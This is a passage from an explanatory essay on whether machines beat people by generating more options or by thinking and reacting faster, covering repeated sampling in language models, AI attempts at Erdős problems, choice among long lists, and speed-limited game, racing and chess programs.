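The chess and handball studies measured whether people's first idea is good, while Gettys measured how many of the good ideas people think of. A person can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. For example, one of Raab and colleagues' positions had six good moves, but their players listed only about two moves per position, so they must usually have missed most of the good ones.

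The tasks also differed. Chess and handball players had met thousands of similar situations and had seen how their choices turned out, while few students had ever had to fix a university's parking. This suggests that people list more of the good options in fields they know well, but the evidence is mixed. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could attract and keep good students, a subject they knew from experience. Their lists were nearly complete. But they also did well on a problem they had no special knowledge of, which was how a penniless foreign student could find a way to live. They came up with 213 actions in total, while 12 undergraduates came up with 127.

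Engelmann and Gettys attribute the difference to divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. The graduates scored almost twice as high as the undergraduates on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. But practice and pay may also have contributed, because the graduates had practised on the first problem and were earning five dollars an hour, while the undergraduates worked for course credit. The graduates had little sense of the difference, guessing that four reasonable actions remained, while the undergraduates guessed five.

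The psychologists Adam Morris, Jonathan Phillips, Karen Huang and Fiery Cushman proposed a mechanism that can account for both sets of results. Their 2021 paper *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* reports nine experiments with nearly 4,000 Americans. Options came to mind more readily if they had been valuable in the past, even when that value was irrelevant to the present task. People then chose among the few options they had thought of based on what the task required. Someone looking for a dinner that can be cooked without an oven might first think of favourite meals, including roast chicken, and then rule out those that need an oven.

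In this account, remembering is already a form of selection, so the formula applies to it too. Suppose a situation allows 1,000 possible actions and the one with the best past record comes to mind first. If past value correlates with present value at 0.5, this first idea has an expected value of 0.5 × 3.24, or 1.62, before the person has compared anything. That is more than the baker can achieve with ten days of study. In an unfamiliar situation, the correlation might be only 0.1, and the expected value would fall to 0.32. A handball player in a familiar kind of attack is close to the first case, and a student thinking about parking is closer to the second.

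A policy network works much like this kind of memory, since it ranks moves by what worked in the positions it trained on. If it trained on far more positions than a person could play, its ranking may correlate more closely with the quality of the moves in rare positions, so its first few candidates are better than a grandmaster's. The machine would then win with a short list and hardly any comparison, and counting the options each side considered would not reveal the difference.

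## What language models gain from generating many candidates

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so asking it the same question many times produces many candidate answers. Something then has to pick one, either a verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program, or a second judgement, such as a vote among the answers. Researchers call this repeated sampling, or best-of-n when it picks the highest-scoring of n answers.

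### How coverage grows

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the model's answers is correct, from precision, how reliably the procedure can then identify a correct answer. Earlier researchers had separated generating options from evaluating them in much the same way.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

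1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Coverage is the average of this chance over all the problems.

Most sets contain both easy and hard problems, which slows the growth of coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. Suppose a model solves half the problems 10 per cent of the time and the other half 0.1 per cent of the time. Coverage is 5 per cent with one attempt, 33 with ten, 55 with 100 and 82 with 1,000. If every problem had the same 5 per cent chance, 100 attempts would already cover more than 99 per cent. In the mixed set, the model soon solves nearly all the easy problems, and each tenfold increase in attempts then adds roughly the same amount of coverage as the last. Brown and colleagues often found a similar pattern in real models.

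| Model and task | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, faults in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

On the software task, the best system of the time solved 43 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each. Making several attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper than making one with a better model. DeepSeek solved 29.6 per cent of the faults with five attempts at each, for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent with one attempt at each, for $51.

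The Pythia figure is less impressive than it looks because only the final answer counted, and a very small model with 10,000 attempts probably got some answers right by luck. On the programming contests, where a lucky guess is much less likely, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 attempts, because repetition doesn't help when the chance of success on each attempt is practically zero.

### Picking the right answer

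Coverage is only an upper limit on the accuracy a user gets. Brown and colleagues tested this on the mathematics problems by raising the number of answers from Llama-3-8B from 100 to 10,000 per problem, which increased coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. To select a final answer, they tried taking the most common one, taking the one that a separate scoring network scored highest, and holding a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. With 10,000 answers per problem, that method picked a wrong answer for more than half of the problems even though a correct one was among the candidates.

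A vote fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the model gives the right answer 5 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, extra votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win, because the error is systematic.

Tests are usually a better way to choose, but some wrong programs pass them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this puts a ceiling on repeated sampling. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30 per cent of the time, a wrong program that passes the tests 10 per cent of the time, and a program that fails them otherwise. Someone who keeps asking until a program passes will end up with a correct one

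30 / (30 + 10) = 75 per cent

of the time. More attempts can't raise this figure, so a stronger model that is right 80 per cent of the time on its first attempt will always do better.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling using short programming tasks that came with a few tests. They ran the programs that passed through a much fuller set of tests, and those programs failed more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, the ceiling was below what GPT-4o achieved with a single attempt.

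One study counted a correct program as a benefit and a wrong program that passed the tests as a penalty, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. This is because the problems still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

Both of these papers are from 2024 and tested models far weaker than today's. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a more recent example, the second round of the First Proof project. The organisers ran four AI systems on ten research problems with no published solutions. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten, so coverage was 70%. A pool of thirty expert referees graded the 39 submitted proofs, with two or three reading each one. Without the referees, a mathematician would have known much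 less about which proofs to trust.

### Open problems in mathematics

Proof assistants such as Lean remove most of this difficulty. If a model writes its proof in Lean's formal language, a program can check every step, and wrong proofs almost never pass. Extra attempts can't do the harm they did with weak tests, so open problems in mathematics are a good place to measure how much extra attempts help.

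Many of the attempts have been on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, lists 1,217 of them on his website, of which 652 were open in late summer 2026. They vary enormously in difficulty. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the ones that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One of these, number 397, turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

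In 2026 Google DeepMind took a broader approach, using an AI system to screen 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). After human experts evaluated the results, 13 of the conjectures counted as solved. The system had found apparently new solutions to five of them, less than 1 per cent of the 700, and had found solutions to the other eight already in the literature. Those eight also count in favour of breadth, because they were options that the people following these problems had missed.

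Announced successes are weak evidence of how often such attempts work. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". To measure the success rate, Bloom picked 68 open conjectures that he considered especially hard and interesting, and the research organisation Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

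In a single attempt, the model could try one approach after another, run calculations and search a library of papers until Lean accepted a proof or the money ran out. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and different settings, which raised the number of problems solved from two to five.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
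|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The original run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. That averages about $10,000 for each of the first two problems and nearly $70,000 for each of the next three.

The three extra problems each cost more than $300 to solve, so on this evidence repeating the original attempt with the same budget would have gained nothing. Astra had disproved problem 1 in the original run, but its prices were about twice what Epoch had assumed, which put the solution over budget at $405. Repetition did matter once the budget was larger, since Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. It made two to five full attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures without solving any. Astra may still be able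 to solve some of these, because a problem it could solve one time in three would remain unsolved after three attempts about 30 per cent of the time.

Writing a proof that the checker accepts can also be expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model settled in 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore have the right idea for one of the 68 conjectures and run out of money before producing a proof that Lean accepts.

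Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list, had solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many were among the over 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. This is a large increase in two months, but the count doesn't show whether OpenAI's model produced better ideas than Astra or made far more attempts.

### Breadth for machines, depth for people

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, reported by the news site Hvylya, Terence Tao said that AI's strength is breadth and that mathematicians should reorganise their work to use it. They would set very broad classes of problems instead of one or two deep ones. In what he called "very complementary science", AI would make all the easy observations first, and human experts would then work on the difficult parts that remained.

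Tao left the difficult parts to people because, in his view, AI systems can't yet build on partial progress. He compared a proof to a climb. A mathematician who can't reach the top can find a handhold, stay there, help others up and try again from that point. An AI system that reaches a dead end doesn't identify which intermediate step is worth keeping.

DeepMind's 700 conjectures fit this picture well, since the system tried many problems and solved a few, most of which somebody had already solved. Later results fit it less well. Bloom, who had criticised the use of his list to measure AI progress, singles out three problems that AI has solved, including the unit distance conjecture, as famous and the subject of numerous earlier papers. Problem 1 of the 68 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest Erdős problem. Machines can clearly now solve some deep problems, though doing so is still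 expensive and unreliable. Tao's point about handholds is harder to judge from these results, because Epoch gave credit only for a complete proof or disproof, not for useful partial progress.

Few fields have a verifier like Lean, and in much of science even a comparison with data can reject the better idea. The Dwarkesh Podcast's introduction to the interview includes the example of Copernicus, whose model had the planets moving around the sun in circles and predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older earth-centred model. A verifier that scored theories by their predictions would therefore have chosen Ptolemy's model.

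### Many answers or one answer many times

If all of a model's answers are versions of one idea, the chance of success, p, will be close to 1 for problems that the idea solves and close to 0 for the rest, so extra attempts will change little. Astra's record looks partly like this. It solved two problems every time and failed at most of the others every time, with only three solved on some attempts.

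Adamczewski and Bloom made a first, admittedly superficial, comparison of the repeated solutions. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. The six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of problem 126. The 12 solutions therefore contained seven arguments, more variety than a model stuck on one idea would produce. The comparison covers only successes, though, and Astra's failures may have been more alike.

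Models' answers vary much less in ordinary writing. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver, with the river more common.

Using several models instead of one would therefore have added little to the list of metaphors. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options, random errors would match only a third of the time. This also affects judging, because a model that checks another's answers will tend to accept the mistakes it would have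 made itself.

### Choosing from a long list

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge options, separately from generating them, by supplying the options. Each question had exactly one right answer, and the researchers lengthened the list from 5 options to 160 by adding wrong ones. In one task the model picked the right diagnosis for a patient, and in another it picked the right passage for answering a question.

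Accuracy fell for every model. On 1,000 questions from the passage task, it dropped from 88.0 to 28.7 per cent for Phi-4-mini, a small model, and from 99.3 to 91.2 per cent for the larger Qwen3-30B. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on the diagnosis task, with lists of up to 640 options.

Some of this fall is unavoidable. Suppose a judge scores every option with errors that follow a bell curve, and the right option scores higher on average by a fixed amount. A longer list still gives more wrong options a chance to score well by luck. The last column below shows how accurate such a judge would be on longer lists if it matched GPT-5.4's accuracy with five options.

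| Options | GPT-5.4 | Judge whose accuracy per option stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 160 | 77.5% | about 83% |
| 320 | 68.0% | about 78% |
| 640 | 49.0% | about 72% |

The comparison is rough, because every figure in the column depends on a handful of mistakes with five options. If the true starting figure were 97 per cent, the judge would get about 74 per cent with 160 options and 59 per cent with 640. GPT-5.4's decline up to 160 options might therefore be no worse than chance would produce, but with 640 it probably judged each option less well than before. Even then, it was about 300 times more likely than a random guess to find the right diagnosis. No people took the test, and a doctor reading 640 possible diagnoses might do worse.

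The length of the text explains only part of the drop in accuracy. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the short list plus 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, its accuracy rose by 1.5 points on the passage task and fell by 8.5 points on the diagnoses. With 160 options, its accuracy on the passage task fell by 33 points.

The models also tended to choose options near the top of the list. Given 160 diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B made 81 per cent of its choices from the first fifth, although the right answers were spread evenly. Numbering the options in reverse didn't remove this tendency, so it depended on their order rather than their numbers. The later the right answer came, the less often the models chose it over an earlier option.

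This preference for early options resembles the Einstellung effect in chess players, which came from looking mostly at the first idea. The model's preference may have a different cause, because Phi-4-mini chose the early options even though it gave more attention to the later ones. Attention is a language model's internal measure of how heavily it weighs each part of a text.

With 160 options, two changes to the procedure each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly 20 points on both tasks, though both required more computation. One was a knockout tournament, in which the model picked a winner from each small group and then compared the winners. The other was to shuffle the list several times and combine the choices. The model had the same knowledge throughout, so much of its trouble came from having to compare everything at once. A classical chess engine avoids this because it evaluates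 each position on its own, and a move's place on the list doesn't affect its score.

### Writing an answer or picking one

Even a short list of candidates can mislead a model. Li, Lin and colleagues (*Ask, Relax, or Act?*, 2026) gave models practical problems, such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment for a group, with some details missing or in conflict. The model had to decide whether to act anyway, ask a question or propose relaxing a requirement. For example, if the same apartment is best whatever an unknown preference turns out to be, the model should just choose it. In one comparison, each model wrote its own answers to 1,080 problems, then chose among four candidate answers to each problem, with exactly one fully correct.

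| Model | Right decision when writing | Right decision when picking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.6% | 83.4% |

Failing to think of the right answer does not seem to have been the models' only weakness, because if it had been, all three should have improved. Astra's errors fell by about half, so it may sometimes have missed options that it could recognise when shown them. Claude got worse, although the right answer was always among the candidates. It asked for information or proposed changes unnecessarily almost twice as often as when it wrote its own answers, which suggests that the wrong candidates misled it on decisions it would otherwise have got right.

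## What remains of the advantage when time is made equal

A program can write hundreds of candidate answers, or examine millions of chess positions, only because it works much faster than a person. Slowing it down should show how much of its advantage depends on speed. The kind of speed that matters varies by task. Races and video games depend on reaction time, the delay between an event and the response, while chess depends on thinking time, how long a player has to deliberate before a move.

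### Driving with a human delay

In 2021, Sony's program GT Sophy raced against some of the world's best players of the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport*. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program learned to drive by trial and error. GT Sophy normally responded within 23 to 30 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), while professional athletes take about 200 to 250.

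Wurman and colleagues tested how much these quick reactions mattered by retraining the program with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds and having it drive alone on the Lago Maggiore track. All three versions set superhuman lap times. GT Sophy's lead was smaller here than on the other tracks. With its normal reaction time, it had lapped in 114.249 seconds, only about a fifth of a second faster than the champion Valerio Gallo, so even a small slowdown from the delays could have wiped out its lead.

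A delay does little harm on an empty track because nothing unexpected happens there. The program receives the shape of the road for about the next six seconds, so it can learn to start each turn a quarter of a second early. Other cars are harder to anticipate, and the researchers did not report racing the delayed versions against people.

At normal speed, GT Sophy lost its first team event against four top drivers by 86 points to 70, then won the rematch three months later by 104 to 52. Its reactions were superhuman both times. Between the events, the researchers improved its training and practice opponents and enlarged its neural network, so the change in result came from better driving.

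The program gained most in the hardest corners. Igor Fraga, another champion, tended to catch up slightly by braking later, then lose more time because he couldn't corner as fast. He said the program had found a line through corners that drivers had never realised was possible, which suggests they had not considered that option. Emily Jones already knew she could brake earlier for the first turn but had judged it better to brake late. She changed her mind after seeing how much faster the program left the corner.

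The contest was unequal in other ways. GT Sophy knew the exact position of every nearby car, including those behind it, and the load on each of its own tyres. The human drivers could change gear and adjust the traction control, but GT Sophy could not. Their controls registered 60 adjustments a second, while GT Sophy could make only ten. Letting it act more often did not substantially improve its performance.

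### A fighting game at human speed

Reaction speed matters more against an opponent who can do something unexpected. In the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, many attacks take effect within a fraction of a second. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes programs that reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with over 200 for people. The programs beat professionals, but critics complained that their reactions were unrealistically fast.

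Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, put each action a program chose into a queue, so that it took effect a fixed number of steps later. Performance fell sharply as the delay grew, both in this game and in five of six older Atari games. A delayed program has to choose an action before it can observe the situation in which the action will take effect. By then its character may be stunned, or the opponent may have moved just out of reach.

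People have the same problem when they return a tennis serve, and their brains seem to solve it by predicting where the ball will be. Firoiu and colleagues therefore added a network that predicted the state of the game at the end of the delay. They tested three versions against a player known as Professor Pro, who was ranked first in Britain and 41st in the world.

| Delay | Predicts ahead? | Days of training | Won | Lost |
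|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | No | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 milliseconds | Yes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 233 milliseconds | Yes | 10 | 2 | 5 |

This is the best evidence here for the speed view, since fast programs had beaten professionals and the slowed ones lost most of their games. But the evidence is weak, because the opponents and training methods also changed and there were only 21 games. The versions that predicted ahead won five of their 15 games, while the one that didn't won none, so better prediction probably made up for part of the delay. The slowed programs could also still act up to 1,800 times a minute, while even professionals at faster-clicking games rarely exceed 400.

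### The dispute over AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, players build bases and command armies in real time, and how many commands they can issue matters as much as how quickly they react. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, each by five games to none. According to Scientific American, critics said the matches were unfair because the program had superhuman speed and precision.

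DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's rate of action, and AlphaStar acted more slowly than its human opponent, MaNa, but it used its fastest moments better. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) found that AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute in one game, compared with MaNa's 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar acted at a rate of 495 a minute and MaNa at 615. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching the selection back and forth between his workers and a building, which achieved almost nothing, whereas AlphaStar reached its peak in the middle of a battle, with every command aimed precisely.

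Korzekwa then looked only at combat. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions a minute for five seconds. In 15 games between professionals, he found nobody who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat, and one winner apparently peaked at 215. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought the question was harder to settle than many critics did. Boing Boing reported one critic's view that the limit was generous because the program had learned from recordings of human games, which are full of pointless clicking, and a stricter limit might have left it too few actions for anything useful.

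In January 2019 the StarCraft II professional MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map as people do. That version had received half as much training as the version without this restriction, so the camera may not have been the reason it lost.

DeepMind then tightened the limits with TLO's help. The new AlphaStar could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports a delay of about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action. At each observation, the program also chose when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later. If those intervals were regular, it would take about 295 milliseconds on average to respond to a surprise, with 185 spent waiting for the next observation and 110 acting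 on it. That is close to a human reaction time.

The slower AlphaStar, which played at roughly human speed, reached the top league in anonymous online games, with ratings above those of 99.8 per cent of ranked players. It won 61 of 90 games in the last stage of testing. These results don't show that it could beat the very best players.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of the program under different action limits and rated them from their games against other programs. A program that never acts has a rating of zero.

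| Action limit | Rating |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of the normal limit | 1145 |
| One-quarter | 1419 |
| One-half | 1536 |
| Normal | 1540 |
| Double | 1411 |
| No limit | 1392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, while cutting it to a tenth made the program nearly 400 points weaker. Removing the limit also weakened the program, perhaps because it concentrated on fast combat in training and learned fewer strategies. All versions had the same fairly short training, so the unlimited version might have caught up with more. Still, the table suggests that a player needs enough speed to carry out a plan and gains little from any extra.

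### Drone racing

In the contests considered so far, the machines read the state of the game directly. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a small drone that instead used its own camera and motion sensors to race three human champions through a series of gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second, according to *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, from the science news service Scimex.

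Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert pilots take about 220. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour travels four metres in those 180 milliseconds. Swift also left the starting block about 120 milliseconds before its human opponents, which would account for roughly a quarter of that half-second lead. But its camera took 30 pictures a second, compared with 120 in the pilots' video. The researchers did not race a slowed version against the champions, so nobody knows how many of the 15 races Swift would have won with human reaction times.

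Guido de Croon, a specialist in flying robots, cautioned in 2023 that wind, changing light and less clearly marked gates would still be serious challenges for an autonomous racing drone. In April 2025 a team from his university, Delft, won a contest in Abu Dhabi with a drone that used a single forward-facing camera, and it beat three former champions. Using one camera made the contest fairer in what each side could see, but the organisers did not slow the drone's reactions to human speed.

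Recent contests that deliberately slow a machine's reactions are hard to find. GT Sophy has become a product, which Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On* describes as a permanent feature of a game with millions of players. The direct evidence on equal reaction times therefore dates mostly from 2018 to 2022 and comes from programs much weaker than those researchers could train today.

| Contest | Machine's delay | Did it win? |
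|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo, driving alone | slowed to 100, 200 and 250 ms | yes |
| Gran Turismo, team races | 23–30 ms, not slowed | lost the first event, won the second |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee | slowed to 200 and 233 ms | no |
| StarCraft II, online in 2019 | 110 ms, plus the wait to look again | usually; ranked above 99.8% of players |
| Drone racing, 2023 | about 40 ms, not slowed | yes, 15 races of 25 |

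### What chess players lose when they hurry

Reaction time does not matter in chess, even in very fast games, because players take turns. Studies of fast chess therefore show how much a person's decisions depend on thinking time.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Kasparov played exhibitions against several strong opponents at once, usually four to eight, dividing his time among them. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon calculated in 1996 that he performed at a rating of about 2646 in these games, roughly 100 points below his tournament rating. He had too little time to calculate far ahead on every board. They concluded that recognising familiar patterns contributes much more to a grandmaster's skill than looking ahead does.

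The psychologist Daniel Lassiter objected in 2000 that the evidence understated the value of search. A loss of 100 rating points lowers a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50 per cent to 36. Lassiter also pointed out that grandmasters did considerably worse against computers in fast games. Gobet and Simon replied that recognition still played the larger part, though they had never claimed that players do without search.

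Machines overtook people at fast chess before they did at slow chess, which supports Lassiter's objection. In August 1994 Kasparov lost a short match of 25-minute games to Chess Genius, a program running on a personal computer. It took nearly three more years, and Deep Blue's special hardware, for a machine to beat him in a match at the normal slow pace. Programs also play worse with less time, so a grandmaster who does worse against them in fast games must lose more strength from the shorter time than they do.

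In 2004 Bruce Burns examined three sets of ordinary tournaments in blitz chess, which gives each player five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 per cent of the usual time. In one set, blitz results accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in players' normal ratings. Differences between players therefore seem to depend largely on a fast process, probably recognition. But the 81 per cent figure measures how players compare with each other, not how well they play, so it would be the same if every player became 300 points weaker in blitz.

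In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to find serious mistakes by 23 grandmasters in slow games and in rapid games, which allowed less than half an hour or so per player plus a few seconds for each move. The grandmasters made about five such mistakes per thousand moves in slow games and nearly seven in rapid ones. Differences in skill can't explain the gap, because the same grandmasters played at both speeds, though their opponents and openings may have differed.

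Both sides of this argument therefore have some support. Grandmasters still play extremely well with a small fraction of their usual time, as Gobet and Simon said, but the lost time leads them to make serious mistakes roughly a third more often.

### Hard positions and easy ones

Blunders may depend more on the position than on the player or the time on the clock. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) tested this in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, using chess positions with at most six pieces, including the kings. Computers have solved all of these positions, so the researchers could identify mistakes with certainty. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

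"Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection" uses 24.6 million decisions from amateur chess games played online and 880,000 from tournament games by strong players. Its measure of how dangerous a position is, called blunder potential and written β, is the number of available blunders divided by the number of legal moves. If a position has 20 legal moves and 18 are blunders, β is 0.9.

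A simple formula roughly predicts how often players go wrong:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a given safe move than a given blunder. The best-fitting value was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half the possible moves are blunders, the formula gives error rates of about 6 per cent for amateurs and 1 per cent for tournament players. When 90 per cent are blunders (β = 0.9), the rates rise to 38 and 8 per cent.

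The position mattered more than skill or time. The internet games allowed three minutes per player. Amateurs rated 1200, with only five to eight seconds left, blundered less often when 40% of the legal moves were blunders (β = 0.4) than players rated 1800 did with most of a minute left when 80% were (β = 0.8). Beyond about ten seconds, extra time on the clock made surprisingly little difference to the overall blunder rate. When it did help, it helped stronger players more.

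These results apply to nearly empty boards and very fast games. They don't show that an hour's thought would be useless in a crowded position. The clock also measures the time a player had left for the rest of the game, not the time spent on the move.

Anderson and colleagues also found that players blundered more often on the moves they spent longer on. This held even among players facing the same position. Spending longer seems to have been a sign that a player didn't know what to do.

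### Why quick moves are often better

Grandmasters show the same pattern in slow games. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals usually know by heart, and checked whether each remaining move matched the one chosen by the engine Stockfish 14.

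In comparisons of moves by the same player in the same game, each extra minute of thought went with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the engine's move. The difference shrank to 1.6 points after accounting for how much time the player had left, how many positions the engine had to search, and how much better its best move was than its second best.

*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026), the published version of the study, reports the same conclusion. According to Silicon Canals, the study covers more than 215,000 moves from around 3,600 games, including the slow games. The Neuroscience News article *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* presents the result as if the extra thinking caused the mistakes.

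A player's slow moves can be less accurate than his quick ones even when the extra thinking helps. Suppose a grandmaster meets two kinds of position, equally often and equally hard for an engine. In the first kind, he recognises a familiar pattern, moves after a minute and is right 80 per cent of the time. In the second, he recognises nothing. He would be right 30 per cent of the time after one minute and 45 per cent after five, so he takes five. If he spent only a minute on every move, his overall accuracy would fall from 62.5 to 55 per cent.

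The researchers can adjust for how hard a position is for the engine, but not for how hard a particular player finds it at the time. Sunde and colleagues describe the problem with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until it favours one strongly enough to choose it. When one move is clearly better, the evidence soon points to it. If a player is still undecided after ten minutes, the moves are probably close in value or the player doesn't understand the position, so a mistake is more likely.

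In Neuroscience News's account, Sunde says the time a player takes may reflect how difficult the position seems. The study also found that, among moves that took equally long, players with ten more minutes left on the clock were 0.6 percentage points more likely to find the best move. This may mean that being short of time is itself distracting.

A better test would give players extra time at random. In 2012 Jerad Moxley, Anders Ericsson and colleagues came closer to this by comparing the move a player first favoured with the move they chose after thinking longer about the same position. Thinking longer improved the choices of stronger and weaker players, on easy and hard problems. Extra time can help people, even if the longest thinks in their games often end badly.

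### What a doubling buys an engine

An engine's thinking time is easier to study, since the engine can play thousands of games against a copy of itself that has half as long. Ken Thompson ran a similar experiment with his chess machine Belle around 1980, varying how many moves ahead each copy searched. One extra move of depth added more than 300 rating points in the shallowest searches and under 200 in the deeper ones. If each extra move multiplies the number of positions by about six, it takes about 2.6 doublings of computation, so the gain per doubling fell from about 130 points to 70.

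Later engines show the same decline over a different range. In tests by the computer chess enthusiast Andreas Strangmüller, the engine Komodo 9.3 gained about 140 points when its time for a whole game doubled from 10 seconds to 20, plus a small allowance for each move. The seventh doubling after that, to about 43 minutes per game, added only about 50 points. A 140-point advantage gives an expected score of 69 per cent, and a 50-point advantage gives 57.

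The gain shrinks partly because deeper searches increasingly confirm the move that a shallower search had already chosen. Strong engines also draw most of their games against each other, which leaves the better one less room to show its superiority. Tests that match an engine against a slower copy of itself probably exaggerate the benefit against other opponents, because the two copies have the same weaknesses and differ only in how deeply they search.

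These figures give a rough idea of how far an engine could slow down before a world champion caught up. Sunde and colleagues give ratings of 3544 for Stockfish 14 and 2856 for Carlsen in December 2021, a gap of 688 points. If Stockfish lost 50 points each time its speed halved, it would lose its lead after about 14 halvings, when it would be running about 14,000 times slower. If it lost points as Komodo did, seven or eight halvings would be enough, and it would be less than 256 times slower. Even this wide range is uncertain, because the two ratings come from separate pools.

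### A grandmaster in a telephone

Running engines on slow hardware avoids some of this guesswork. In August 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, played human masters at a tournament in Buenos Aires. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, over 6,000 times fewer than Deep Blue. It won nine games and drew one, which corresponds to a rating of 2898, higher than any person had ever held. Ten games against opponents well below world championship level can't establish a rating that precisely, but they clearly show that a program could play very strongly on a phone.

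Michael Hippke made a more systematic estimate in the 2020 post *Measuring hardware overhang*. He measured how strongly Stockfish 8 played as he reduced its computation, then worked out which old computers could have supplied each amount. He estimated that the program would have matched Kasparov on a 100-megahertz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Engines that rely on large neural networks did less well on slow hardware because each evaluation requires much more computation.

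A classical engine with a modern program can therefore play as well as the best human on a small fraction of modern hardware. This is weaker evidence against the speed view than it first appears, because Pocket Fritz was still about 20,000 times faster than a person who examines one position a second. Slowing the phone to that pace would take more than 14 halvings of its speed. Even if each halving lowered its rating by only 50 points, it would lose over 700 points and finish at about 2200, far below a grandmaster. The loss would probably be larger, since each halving lowers the rating more when the search is already shallow.

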